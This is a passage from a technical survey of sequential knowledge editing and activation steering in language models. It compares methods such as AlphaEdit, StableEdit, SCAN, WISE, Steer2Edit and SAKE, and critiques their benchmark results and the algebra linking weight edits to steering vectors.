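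AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where it had 99.8% success and lost only 4 points of locality. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the models' designs are the cause. Gemma-2 normalises the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so a change to W₂ does not change the residual stream proportionally. But the evidence for this explanation is weak for both models. Even the unedited Phi-3 scored close to chance on CounterFact, which suggests a problem with the test. Another group got AlphaEdit to 74% success on zsRE in Gemma-2-2B after 1,000 edits, compared with 0.4% after 2,000 in Suresh and Hariharan's study.

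AlphaEdit also leaves other facts about the edited subject unprotected. Methods that limit the value shift at least disturb those facts less. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) multiply each entry of the new value by its gradient in the loss, keep the entries with the largest products and retrain only those. Chen and colleagues use sparse value shifts with a similar aim. Xu, Ma and colleagues report that their method preserved more than 70% of general abilities in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B during sequential editing. Without it, ROME increased the sum of the absolute weights in GPT-2 XL's edited matrix by 317%, and MEMIT increased it by 61%.

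### Keeping successive updates from adding up

Even a small leak becomes harmful if thousands of edits push in the same direction. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, the later version of their DeltaEdit paper, measure the combined effect on an edited fact e as

noiseₑ = |Σ Δᵢkₑ|² − |Δₑkₑ|²

where Δᵢ is the update from edit i. The noise is zero if the other edits leave the layer's output for kₑ alone. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit's updates responded much less to the keys of other edits than MEMIT's did, yet its success rate still declined. The decline was gradual until the average noise passed a certain level, and then it became steep.

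DeltaEdit limits the noise by making new value shifts perpendicular to earlier ones when needed, but earlier shifts eventually fill the space, so values can become as crowded as keys. In GPT-2 XL, where a value has 1,600 entries, DeltaEdit protects at most the 1,200 strongest directions, which leaves at least 400 for new shifts.

The gains on CounterFact were clear, but on zsRE DeltaEdit barely improved on AlphaEdit. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, success was 94.9% with DeltaEdit and 94.5% with AlphaEdit. Cao and colleagues suggest that answers in zsRE resemble one another less, so their value shifts already overlap less. They also ran a stricter test, in which an edit succeeded only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. The simpler restrictions, RECT and PRUNE, scored zero on this test on CounterFact in Llama-3-8B, while AlphaEdit scored 77%.

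Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied methods that survive far longer sequences. UltraEdit and RLEdit both use what they call lifelong normalisation. As in MEND, each edit begins with a key and the gradient at the matrix's output. The method joins the two into one vector z and rescales every entry:

z̃ = (z − m) / σ

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over all edits so far. The method then finds an update that moves each key's value along its rescaled gradient, with a penalty on the update's size.

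Gradients for different facts share a common component that would add up from edit to edit. Subtracting the mean removes this component, so the updates mostly do not reinforce one another. Ma and colleagues measured the angle between consecutive updates in GPT-J and found it close to 90 degrees with normalisation but not without it.

This would also explain why early edits can help later ones. The researchers made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 200 steps, then repeated the second half on a model without the first half. The later edits worked better on the model that already had the earlier ones. More edits give a better estimate of the mean, so less of the shared push remains in each update. The early facts need not be related to the later ones, since warming up on medical facts instead of facts from the target set changed the scores by only 0.43 points on average.

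Ma and colleagues prove that the estimate of the mean improves if the distribution of gradients changes ever more slowly. But slow change depends on small updates, which depend on good estimates, so the proof assumes part of the stability it is meant to explain. Their bound on the error in the spread of the gradients also levels off at a constant rather than falling to zero. In practice, they did find that their running estimates settled down.

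Ma and colleagues built StableEdit by adding a warm-up stage and full whitening of the gradients to UltraEdit. On the WikiBigEdit test set, StableEdit reached 78.9% success in Mistral-7B, compared with 77.0% without the warm-up and 39.1% without normalisation. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its generalisation and locality were almost the same as those of the model edited without normalisation. Without normalisation, the updates had become too small to change the answers. The comparison is therefore not evidence that normalisation prevents damage, although Ma and colleagues describe the 39.1% result as a collapse.

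StableEdit still had 72.4% success and 66.9% generalisation after 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a separate set of five language tasks, the edited model performed about as well as the unedited one through 30,000 edits. StableEdit takes about 0.1 seconds per edit, compared with 6 seconds for AlphaEdit. It works much less well on questions that depend on the consequences of an edit. In the Mistral test, accuracy on questions that needed several steps of reasoning was 37.2%, compared with 29.9% for the version that had hardly changed the model.

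*DynEdit* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) edits long answers by dividing them into overlapping windows and computing a separate value shift for each. It places more windows and more weight on tokens where the unedited model's uncertainty is high, since names and dates often fall there. On reworded questions to Llama-3-8B, this raised a score for word overlap with the right answer from 73.0 to 79.9. DynEdit does not clearly reduce side effects, however. When it was built on MEMIT, Llama-3's strict score for following instructions fell from 69.5% to 63.0%, slightly below the 64.2% of AnyEdit, the fixed-window method it extends.

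### Separating the edited fact from its neighbours

Facts about one subject share a key, so an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city can leave the model's answer about its builder unchanged only if the shift in the value doesn't affect that answer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, try to learn such shifts with a method called DiKE.

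DiKE trains a small network to split the subject's vector hₛ into two parts, using the vector hᵣ at the end of the prompt to indicate the relation:

z_rel = f(W₁hₛ + W₂hᵣ) and z_other = f(W₃hₛ + W₄hᵣ)

These four matrices belong to the small network, not the language model. The small network is trained to make the two parts differ from each other and to reconstruct hₛ from both together. Each part should also work in place of hₛ for its own questions, so that z_rel produces the city and z_other produces the builder. To make an edit, DiKE searches for a change to z_rel alone and converts it into a rank-one weight update, with a penalty on any change to z_other.

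Zhang and colleagues report that DiKE preserved other facts about the subject much better than existing methods in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and made the edits about as successfully. It is the only method in this section aimed directly at the largest known side effect of a single edit. However, its network learns what to protect from training examples of other facts about a subject, so it may miss relations unlike those examples.

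DiKE assumes that a model's vectors contain separable parts, and an older experiment on GPT-2 small supports this. Chaudhary and Geiger tried to change the country the model gives for a city without changing the continent, in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024). They ran the model on Toronto but replaced some features with their values for Tokyo. If those features carry only the country, the model should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

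Chaudhary and Geiger trained a method to find suitable directions for this task. With those directions, the swap at layer 1 changed the country in 94% of cases and kept the continent in 93%. With individual neurons, it changed the country in 96% of cases but kept the continent in only 46%. The best of four sparse autoencoders did little better than neurons, at 95% and 51%, and the other three did worse. The autoencoders, which had learned their features without labels, had missed the separate directions that the trained method found.

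The experiment covered 40 cities, one small model and autoencoders from 2024, so it provides little evidence about current autoencoders. The same cities appeared in training and testing, which should have made the task easier. Despite its narrow scope, the experiment is a reason to ask for direct evidence when a method relies on sparse features to isolate a fact.

SCAN relies on them. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, use transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP layer with a few active features. For each fact, SCAN builds an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced the answer. The direct influence of feature u on feature v is approximately

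z_u × ∂z_v/∂z_u

where z is a feature's activation. If A is the matrix of all direct influences, the total over paths of every length is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I when A is small enough. SCAN discards weak connections and edits the output vectors of the remaining features that are active at the subject's last token.

Limiting the edit to the subject's last token was essential. Prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, both Dutch speakers, activated two of the same features. The words most strongly linked to those features were names of languages such as Spanish, Korean and Hindi, so editing the features could change the model's answers about anyone's native language. In Qwen3-8B, when all features were included, the edited prompt's features overlapped slightly more with those for neighbouring subjects than with those for rewordings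 (0.30 versus 0.26, where 1 is a complete match). With only the features at the subject's last token, the overlap was 0.16 for neighbours and 0.59 for rewordings. SCAN's features can therefore distinguish between subjects, but the usual locality prompts in CounterFact and zsRE hardly test whether they can distinguish between two facts about the same subject.

### Storing edits behind a gate

SCAN leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores the edited feature vectors separately and adds their effect to the residual stream only if the new prompt's features overlap enough with those of a stored edit. GRACE uses a simpler test. It stores a replacement vector for each edit and applies it when the model's internal vector lies within a set distance of the one stored for that edit. MELO also uses distance but stores small added weight matrices instead of replacement vectors.

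Liu and colleagues compared these methods with AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. Each cell gives success, generalisation and locality in percent.

| Method | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97.7; 39.6; 45.9 | 94.5; 82.4; 78.1 |
| GRACE | 100; 1.0; 99.8 | 99.9; 27.4; 100 |
| MELO | 90.1; 59.7; 48.1 | 88.5; 70.2; 88.6 |
| SCAN | 100; 86.7; 95.1 | 100; 91.1; 99.9 |

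GRACE's gate is too narrow. It almost never affects an unrelated question, but rewording the edited question usually produces an internal vector too far from the stored one to trigger the edit. MELO's results on CounterFact are consistent with a gate that is too wide and also opens for many neighbours. The same trade-off applies to edits to the weights. A gate makes the boundary between affected and unaffected questions explicit, but deciding where to put it is no easier.

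SCAN places the gate best in these tests, but it has to build an attribution graph for each new prompt to determine whether to apply an edit. Liu and colleagues report that SCAN preserved scores on six general benchmarks through 3,000 edits. But if the gate stays closed on the benchmark questions, the unedited model answers them, so its abilities are intact however crude the stored edits are. Showing that sparse features matter would require putting AlphaEdit's updates behind the same gate.

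WISE copies W₂, stores all its edits in the copy, and uses the copy only when its output differs enough from that of the original. Xu, Lan and colleagues tested WISE on zsRE with Llama-2-7B in *Knowledge Decoupling via Orthogonal Projection for Lifelong Editing of Large Language Models* (2025). Success fell from 98% after one edit to 77% after 1,000, and generalisation from 92% to 72%, while locality stayed at 100%. GRACE kept 97% success after 1,000 edits, but its generalisation was 8%, the same as after a single edit. Using the copy selectively protects WISE's original knowledge, but the edits share one matrix and can interfere with one another. Average success on the first 50 edits was 36% lower after 3,000 edits than after 50.

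Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "Smithan River" after two edits about Smith Mountain Dam. It is a poor example because the edits give conflicting answers, Swan River and Smith River, to nearly the same question. The loss across the first 50 edits is much better evidence.

KDE adds to WISE's design a rule that each new edit must change the copy in directions perpendicular to earlier keys. After 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, it had 95% success, 86% generalisation and 94% locality. In longer sequences, continuing to train the gate alongside the edits reduced success. After 2,000 edits, success was 70%, compared with 93% without that part of the training. KDE therefore trains the gate only during the early edits. A separate store can become crowded much as the original weights can, but it is easier to discard.

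### Which results are comparable

Each row below gives one of the longest sequences in these studies for a Llama model. The scores are percentages.

| Method | Edits | Model | Test set | Success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact, two answers compared | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |
| DeltaEdit | 3,000 | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact, top prediction | 93.9 | 56.5 | 34.2 |
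| StableEdit | 500,000 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WikiBigEdit | 72.4 | 66.9 | 53.8 |
| SCAN | 1,000 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CounterFact | 100 | 86.7 | 95.1 |
| WISE | 1,000 | Llama-2-7B | zsRE | 77 | 72 | 100 |
| KDE | 1,000 | Llama-2-7B | zsRE | 95 | 86 | 94 |

Only WISE and KDE can be compared directly, because their scores come from the same study with the same model and questions. The locality column is especially misleading because it mixes two measures. For WISE and KDE, locality is how often an answer stays the same after editing, so an unedited model would score 100%. StableEdit's locality score is how often the model answers an unrelated question correctly. The unedited model scored only 38.9% on that measure, so StableEdit's 53.8% is a gain of about 15 points.

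These edits can also raise a model's locality, its score on unrelated questions, which suggests that they do more than insert facts. After 20,000 edits with StableEdit, the locality of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.3% to 69.2% on FEVER, a set of claims to judge as true or false. The model had probably learned the expected answer format. That may be useful, but the higher score can hide the loss of other knowledge.

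AlphaEdit appears in most of these studies, so its results can be roughly compared across them. On zsRE with Llama-3 models, three studies found similar success rates: 94.5% after 2,000 edits (Fang and colleagues), 94.5% after 3,000 (Cao and colleagues) and 86.1% after 20,000 (Ma and colleagues). On CounterFact, its success rate fell from 99% to about 50% between 2,000 and 5,000 edits. With Mistral-7B, it scored zero on all four of Ma and colleagues' test sets after about 20,000 edits. The number of edits a method can handle therefore also depends on the model and the test set.

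Results depend just as much on how edits are scored. In Cao and colleagues' test of 3,000 CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's generalisation score in Llama-3-8B was 85% when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, and 54% when it had to be the top prediction. A method with a lower published score could easily be the better one by the stricter standard.

Ma and colleagues compared StableEdit only with other methods that change the weights, and the tests of SCAN and WISE used far fewer than 500,000 edits. It is therefore unclear whether normalised updates or gated stores would do less harm over a long sequence of edits.

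## How a weight edit and a steering vector are related

ROME searches for a new value by, in effect, steering the model at one layer and one token, then writes the result into W₂. A weight edit and a steering vector can therefore add the same vector to the residual stream, but they differ in which inputs receive it.

### One vector, two triggers

Let k(x) be the key that the edited layer receives for an input x. After a ROME edit, the layer returns

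Ŵk(x) = Wk(x) + p(kₑ, k(x)) δ

where p is the interference coefficient, here between the edited key and the key for x. Plain steering adds a vector v at a fixed strength s, so the layer returns

Wk(x) + s v

The term s v is the same for every input, so steering is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, a constant vector that some layers add to their output. If v = δ and s = 1, the two methods have the same effect on the edited fact, where p is 1, but different effects on almost all other inputs. The table shows this for the small layer used earlier, with the edited key (1, 1), the value shift (0, 2) and C equal to the identity.

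| Key | p | The edit adds | Steering adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited fact | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0), partly overlapping | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (1, −1), perpendicular | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, −1), opposite | −1 | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |

The coefficient p works as a trigger, but a crude one, because it has no threshold.

An edit can also act much like a steering vector if the layer receives similar vectors for all inputs. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent edit the weights of a small model that reads images. When the model extracted tables from Arabic documents, its internal vectors at the first token of the answer were nearly the same for every page, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93. Without whitening, an edit triggered by one page's vector would affect a typical other page at about 93% strength. The vectors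 still held information about the page. In a related task, a linear test on them could distinguish pages with tables from pages of prose almost perfectly. A well-chosen trigger direction can therefore be selective even when the raw vectors are almost parallel. This is also the reason for whitening keys.

### What each one disturbs

Suppose a later layer reads a feature along a unit vector f. The edit changes that reading by p (δ · f), and steering changes it by s (v · f). The edit therefore disturbs the feature only if the keys overlap and the value shift overlaps with f. Ungated steering disturbs it on every input if the steering vector overlaps with f.

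In the earlier example of six features in three dimensions, steering one feature by 1 moves each of the others up or down by about 0.45. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.016, so the false signal in other features is faint enough for the model to filter out. But this signal grows with the strength of steering. At ten times a feature's normal level, it reaches 0.16 for a typical feature and more for related ones, such as "is in Italy" when someone steers towards Rome.

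Steering can weaken even features that the added vector does not overlap with. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before passing it to each layer. If the stream has length r and the added vector is perpendicular to it with length s, everything already in the stream is multiplied by r/√(r² + s²) after rescaling, or about 0.71 when the two lengths are equal. A weight edit can have the same effect, but mainly at tokens whose keys match the edit's key.

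However, overlap between directions is a poor guide to which behaviours will change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models. The similarity of the steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects. The linear calculation covers only the first step after the vector enters the stream, and later layers can amplify or cancel the predicted effect. A direction found by contrasting two sets of prompts also may not be the one that later layers use.

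A gate can confine steering to the inputs that need it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses logistic regression to find a boundary between desirable and undesirable internal vectors, then uses it to decide when to intervene. For compassion, the two groups of vectors hardly overlapped, even in early layers. For honesty, they overlapped partly, so any boundary would sometimes steer an honest response or miss a dishonest one. Weight edits have a similar problem when keys overlap, because an edit to one key leaks into another.

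Steering also ends as soon as the operator stops adding the vector, whereas an edit stays until someone subtracts it. Subtraction restores the original weights if the edit was the only one, but not if later edits built on it. Suppose someone makes edit 1 and then edit 2, with value shift δ₂ = v₂ − (W + Δ₁)k₂. If they later subtract Δ₁, the layer returns

(W + Δ₂)k₂ = v₂ − Δ₁k₂ = v₂ − p(k₁, k₂) δ₁

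for the second key. Edit 2 had compensated for the leak from edit 1, and the compensation is still there after the leak has gone.

### Stronger control, lower quality

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight changes and steering into one formula. For a linear layer with input h, weights W and bias b, the output becomes

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. Steering changes only b. Fine-tuning one layer can change both W and b. LoRA, a cheap and popular form of fine-tuning, changes W by the product of two thin matrices. A ROME edit also fits, with a rank-one ΔW and no change to b.

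They studied how strength affects a model's preference for a trait and its utility, meaning its general ability to write a valid answer. For each prompt they prepared one answer that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, the two measures are

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

For example, if the probabilities of the two answers are 0.03 and 0.01, preference is 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If stronger steering changes them to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.20 but utility falls to −4.60. The answer that shows the trait is now more likely relative to the other, but the model is less likely to give either one.

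Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They made their weight changes to W₂. Steering, LoRA and direct weight changes produced similar curves. Preference rose almost linearly at low strength and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and fell as strength moved away from zero in either direction.

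Their explanation is that training leaves a model's vectors near a limited region, or manifold, and that the later layers work badly on vectors outside it. They model this loss as a factor

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−q)

which is 1 where the steered vector meets the region, at m = m₀, and falls as m moves away. They then fit preference as (αm + β)D(m) + c and utility as β′D(m) + c′. The fits are close, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But m₀, L and q take different values for positive and negative m, so the preference curve has up to nine adjustable numbers, and many smooth curves would fit as well. The distance from the region is itself one of the fitted quantities, so the fits don't show that leaving it causes the damage.

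The utility measure also counts only the two prepared answers as valid, so a steered model that wrote an equally good restaurant review in different words would score lower on utility. Xu and colleagues measured utility on the same prompts as preference, so similar curves do not show that the methods have similar side effects on unrelated prompts, where a selective edit should differ most from a constant vector.

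Selectivity brought no visible benefit for these traits. Xu and colleagues trained all three kinds of intervention with a new objective, SPLIT, which rewards a larger preference while keeping both answers likely. On AxBench, a single vector scored 1.65 out of 2 in both models on a combined measure of concept, instruction-following and fluency, while changing the weights directly scored 1.62 in Gemma and 1.43 in Qwen. A personality trait is supposed to affect every answer, so a method that acts on every input has an advantage that it would not have for a fact.

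### When steering can replace a weight change

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. In most current models, an MLP layer has two input matrices rather than one, and it computes

W₂k, with k = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If fine-tuning changes all three matrices slightly, the output changes by approximately

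ΔW₂k + W₂Δk

Steering the layer's input changes only the key, so it can imitate the second term but not the first. A fact edit consists entirely of the first term, which steering the layer's output can reproduce by adding ΔW₂k(x) for each input x. If the edit changes only W₂, this match is exact for an edit of any size, because the key stays the same.

Adila and colleagues recommend steering even later, after the MLP output has joined the residual stream, because the stream also includes attention's output. On six question-answering and reasoning tasks, this came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The method adds W_b φ(W_a h), where W_a and W_b are thin matrices, so the added vector depends on the input. When they trained only fixed vectors, the average gap grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points. Letting the vector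 vary with the input therefore helped even on general tasks, none of which involved inserting particular facts.

They also argue that weight changes and steering can do more together than either can alone. Suppose the residual stream carries a number x, and the MLP layer adds F(x), which equals x for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The block then leaves −1 unchanged and turns 1 into 2, but the desired outputs are −2 and 2. Rescaling F(x) cannot change the output for −1, because F(−1) is 0. Doubling the block's output turns −1 into −2, but it also turns 1 into 4. Removing F(x) and then doubling the output gives both desired results.

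In practice, weight changes and steering that are trained together tend to learn the same thing, because both start by correcting the largest errors. Adila and colleagues therefore forced the outputs of the two to be perpendicular. The largest gain they report over either method alone is 3.8 points, from 84.7% for a small LoRA to 88.5% for joint training on a set of yes-or-no questions, but a larger LoRA with slightly more parameters than the joint method reached 88.4%. Joint training beat all the alternatives in three of nine combinations of model and task, by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Adila and colleagues note that the theory may fail for large changes, and they did not study wider side effects.

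Some steering that depends on the input can still become a permanent weight change. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, train a quadratic score for a concept, f(h) = hᵀAh + wᵀh + c, and steer in the direction that raises it fastest:

h + α(2Ah + w) = (I + 2αA)h + αw

If a linear layer computes h = Wk + b, adding α(2Ah + w) to h is equivalent to replacing W with (I + 2αA)W and b with (I + 2αA)b + αw. When A = 0, only the bias changes, by αw, which is ordinary steering with a constant vector. Researchers have proved that, among smooth scores, only quadratic and simpler ones give steering that a linear layer can absorb exactly. In their tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, steering with a quadratic score matched or beat a constant vector.

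A yes-or-no gate does not have this form, so a gated store such as GRACE cannot be folded exactly into W₂. But a nonlinear neuron can approximate a gate. In Hennara and colleagues' study, the agent built neurons that changed the output format for pages of prose but not for pages with tables.

### From a steering vector to rank-one edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which parts of a model to edit. They collect responses that do and don't show a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, and subtract the average layer outputs of one group from those of the other. This gives a vector v for each attention or MLP layer. Each attention head or MLP neuron i, with output weights Wᵢ, then receives the rank-one edit

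ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ, where v̂ = v/|v| and k̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀv / |Wᵢᵀv|

The direction k̂ᵢ plays the part of the whitened key in ROME, but it makes the edit respond to inputs for which the component already writes along v. For an input h, the change in output is

ΔWᵢh = λᵢ (v̂ · Wᵢh) v̂ / |Wᵢᵀv̂|

The edit thus rescales the component's existing output along v̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. This is a sensible way to strengthen or weaken an existing behaviour, but it would be a poor way to insert a fact. If a component's output has no part along the "Rome" direction when it processes the Eiffel Tower, rescaling would not add one.

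The strength λᵢ depends on gᵢ, the cosine between v and the component's output for an average input:

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) max(|gᵢ| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

For example, with ρ = 0.5 and a = 0.8, components with |gᵢ| below 0.4 get no edit, and one with gᵢ = 0.45 gets an edit of strength 0.5. Most of the components selected for refusal and truthfulness were attention heads, whereas shortening a model's reasoning required edits to many MLP neurons.

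In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Steer2Edit's edits raised the refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak attack from 49.9% to 88.2%, but lowered average accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks from 35.5% to 28.0%. Sun and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the unedited model wrongly refused 60% of them. When steering raised wrong refusals to 66%, the refusal rate under attack was 60.5%. With about the same rate of wrong refusals, Steer2Edit's refusal rate under attack was 28 points higher.

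Sun and colleagues also tested whether the trigger matters by replacing k̂ᵢ with the component's average input, which should make the edit take effect on most inputs, much as steering does. Each cell in the table gives the result for the target behaviour, then average benchmark accuracy in percent.

| Model | Target | Selective trigger | Average-input trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | refusal, % | 88.2; 28.0 | 87.9; 21.8 |
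| Mistral-7B | refusal, % | 73.2; 40.2 | 77.5; 34.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | truthful answers, % | 57.0; 44.4 | 55.8; 44.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | truthful answers, % | 53.1; 62.7 | 50.4; 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | reasoning length, tokens | 3,467; 79.0 | 3,266; 51.1 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | reasoning length, tokens | 4,445; 72.1 | 5,216; 66.7 |

Accuracy was lower with the average-input trigger in five of the six models, which fits the algebra, but the comparison tests selectivity only where attention heads were edited. Sun and colleagues treat each MLP neuron as a component with a single input, so k̂ᵢ is a number, and changing it can alter only the sign or size of the edit. In Qwen3 they edited only neurons, so the 28-point drop there must have a cause other than selectivity. In Gemma they edited only attention heads, and accuracy hardly differed between the triggers. The best evidence that a less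 selective trigger does more collateral damage comes from Llama-2, where nearly all the edits were to attention heads.

Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit to produce refusals, using harmful prompts as the keys to edit and harmless prompts as the keys to preserve. The refusal rate rose by only 0.4 points. They attribute this small increase to the null-space constraint, but AlphaEdit also changed only one MLP layer, while their own method changed many components. The test therefore can't show whether the constraint or the smaller number of edited components limited the effect.

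A model's design can make its triggers more selective. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained transformers whose MLP units multiply two detectors, A and B, each with a value between 0 and 1. An edit to a unit's output weights has its full effect only when both detectors are fully on. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.1, the edit acts at 9% strength. Oskin wrote ordinary steering directions into these units and found the edits 50 to 184 times more local in deep layers than edits to conventional neurons. This approach requires training a model in a new way, so it can't be used to repair existing models.

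### From a prompt to a weight change

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, derive weight changes from instructions. Suppose attention produces the vector a at some token when the prompt has no instruction, and a + d when it has one. The first MLP matrix W₁ gives the same result in both cases if it changes by

Δ = W₁d aᵀ / |a|²

because (W₁ + Δ)a = W₁(a + d). Adding d to the layer's output bias accounts for the residual stream. In a simple transformer block, the two changes reproduce the effect of the instruction exactly, but only at that token. For another vector a′, the change to W₁ acts at strength (a · a′)/|a|², which is the interference coefficient without whitening.

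To get one change that works for all tokens, Mazzawi and colleagues minimise the total squared error over a set of examples. The best constant vector is then the average of the differences dᵢ, which is how researchers usually compute a steering vector. The best matrix change is

Δ = (Σ W₁dᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

This formula has the same form as MEMIT's update, with ρI in place of C₀. ρI only limits the size of the change, unlike C₀, and Mazzawi and colleagues set ρ to zero in several experiments. The formula therefore includes nothing specific to protect other facts, and Mazzawi and colleagues did not measure how the change affected them.

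The method was tested on Gemma 3 1B. With ten examples, the model added or multiplied three numbers without being told to, and was right every time. When it rewrote toxic sentences politely, toxicity fell from 90.5% to 6.2%, about as low as with a written instruction. When asked to name a country's capital, it was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 79.0% with the instruction. Even this task mostly concerns behaviour, since the model already knew the capitals and the weight change had to determine which fact it gave.

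In their test with invented dictionaries, Mazzawi and colleagues did put new facts into the weights. After they encoded 32 pairs of keys and values, the model correctly answered 91% of questions whose wording matched the examples, but only 43% of those worded differently. With four pairs, the figures were 100% and 83%. The unmodified model scored 100% with the dictionary in its prompt. They attribute the gap to overfitting. In terms of keys, a reworded question produces internal vectors that match the stored ones too weakly to trigger the new answer.

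### Where the equivalence fails

Apart from these dictionaries, the experiments that link weight changes to steering concern behaviours or general tasks. Such changes can succeed by making better use of what a model already has, whereas a fact edit has to supply something the model lacks, and for one subject only. Hennara and colleagues describe an edit by an AI agent that raised a small model's score on maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Later analyses found that the edit was a form of activation steering and worked mainly by stopping the model from reasoning in endless loops. In their own study, edits cut character errors on English documents by up to 46%, mostly by correcting the output format. On Arabic handwriting, which the model could barely read, one run cut errors by 20% and another, with a larger budget, raised them by 10%.

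The algebra is also exact for only one layer. Even a constant steering vector changes the input to the next layer, where nonlinear functions make its effect depend on the prompt. Weight edits also change the inputs to later layers, so MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer.

Some models cannot store a steering vector as a bias. Gemma's MLP layers have no biases, so Mazzawi and colleagues had to approximate the vector by changing W₂. This works well only if the sampled keys are representative of later ones. Zhu and Khalili can fold their steering into a normalisation layer only if it treats each entry of the vector separately; otherwise, they have to fold it into the matrices that follow.

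Token position matters most for facts. ROME's edit acts mainly at "Tower", whereas steering usually acts on every token, including the one from which the model predicts the answer. A vector strong enough to change "Paris" to "Rome" at that token would also push the model towards "Rome" after "The capital of Japan is". To imitate the edit, the operator would have to add the vector only where the model has just processed the name of the Eiffel Tower, at a strength that depends on how well the key matches. Steering would then need the same trigger as the weight edit, and it would also affect the same inputs with overlapping keys.

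## Steering compared with editing, and the two combined

Steering can insert a fact without changing the weights if a gate confines it to relevant questions. Published results range from scores close to ROME's to almost complete failure, depending on how researchers compute the steering and what the model has to do with the fact. More recent work combines steering with weight edits and with facts written into the prompt.

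### A learned map behind a gate

*SAKE* steers the last layer's vector at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next word. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it starts with about 100 wordings of the prompt, which another language model can write. The model first processes each wording unchanged, which produces source vectors that lead to "Paris". It then processes each wording again after an instruction not to mention Paris and to repeat a sentence ending in "Rome", which produces target vectors.

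Ordinary steering would add the difference between the two averages, μₜ − μₛ, to every vector. SAKE instead computes a map

m(h) = Ah + b, with A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2) and b = μₜ − Aμₛ

The covariance matrices Σₛ and Σₜ describe how the vectors in each set vary around their average. The map shifts and reshapes the source vectors so that their average and covariance match those of the target vectors. If both sets are normally distributed, it does this with the least total movement, which makes it an optimal transport map.

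A one-dimensional example shows why this can help with rewordings. Suppose the source values have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target values have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary steering adds 3 to every value, while SAKE maps each value h to 0.5h + 4. Ordinary steering moves an unusual wording with the value 0 to 3, which is four target standard deviations from the target average. SAKE moves it to 4, which is two away.

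SAKE compares a new prompt's embedding, a vector that summarises the text, with the average embedding of the known wordings, and applies the map only if the distance between them is below a threshold. The table gives success, generalisation and locality, in percent, for the first 2,000 edits in CounterFact. The fixed vector, μₜ − μₛ, uses the same gate, so its locality should be about the same as SAKE's.

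| Method | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6; 73.7; 82.7 | 100.0; 68.2; 93.5 |
| Fixed vector | 85.1; 35.5; not given | 91.1; 40.7; not given |
| SAKE | 97.0; 84.9; 84.5 | 97.7; 82.0; 85.6 |

SAKE generalised better than ROME in both models, but ROME had clearly better locality in Llama-2. The researchers reset the model after every ROME edit, so the comparison leaves out the damage from accumulated ROME edits. They applied all of MEMIT's edits at once, and MEMIT did much worse than SAKE or ROME.

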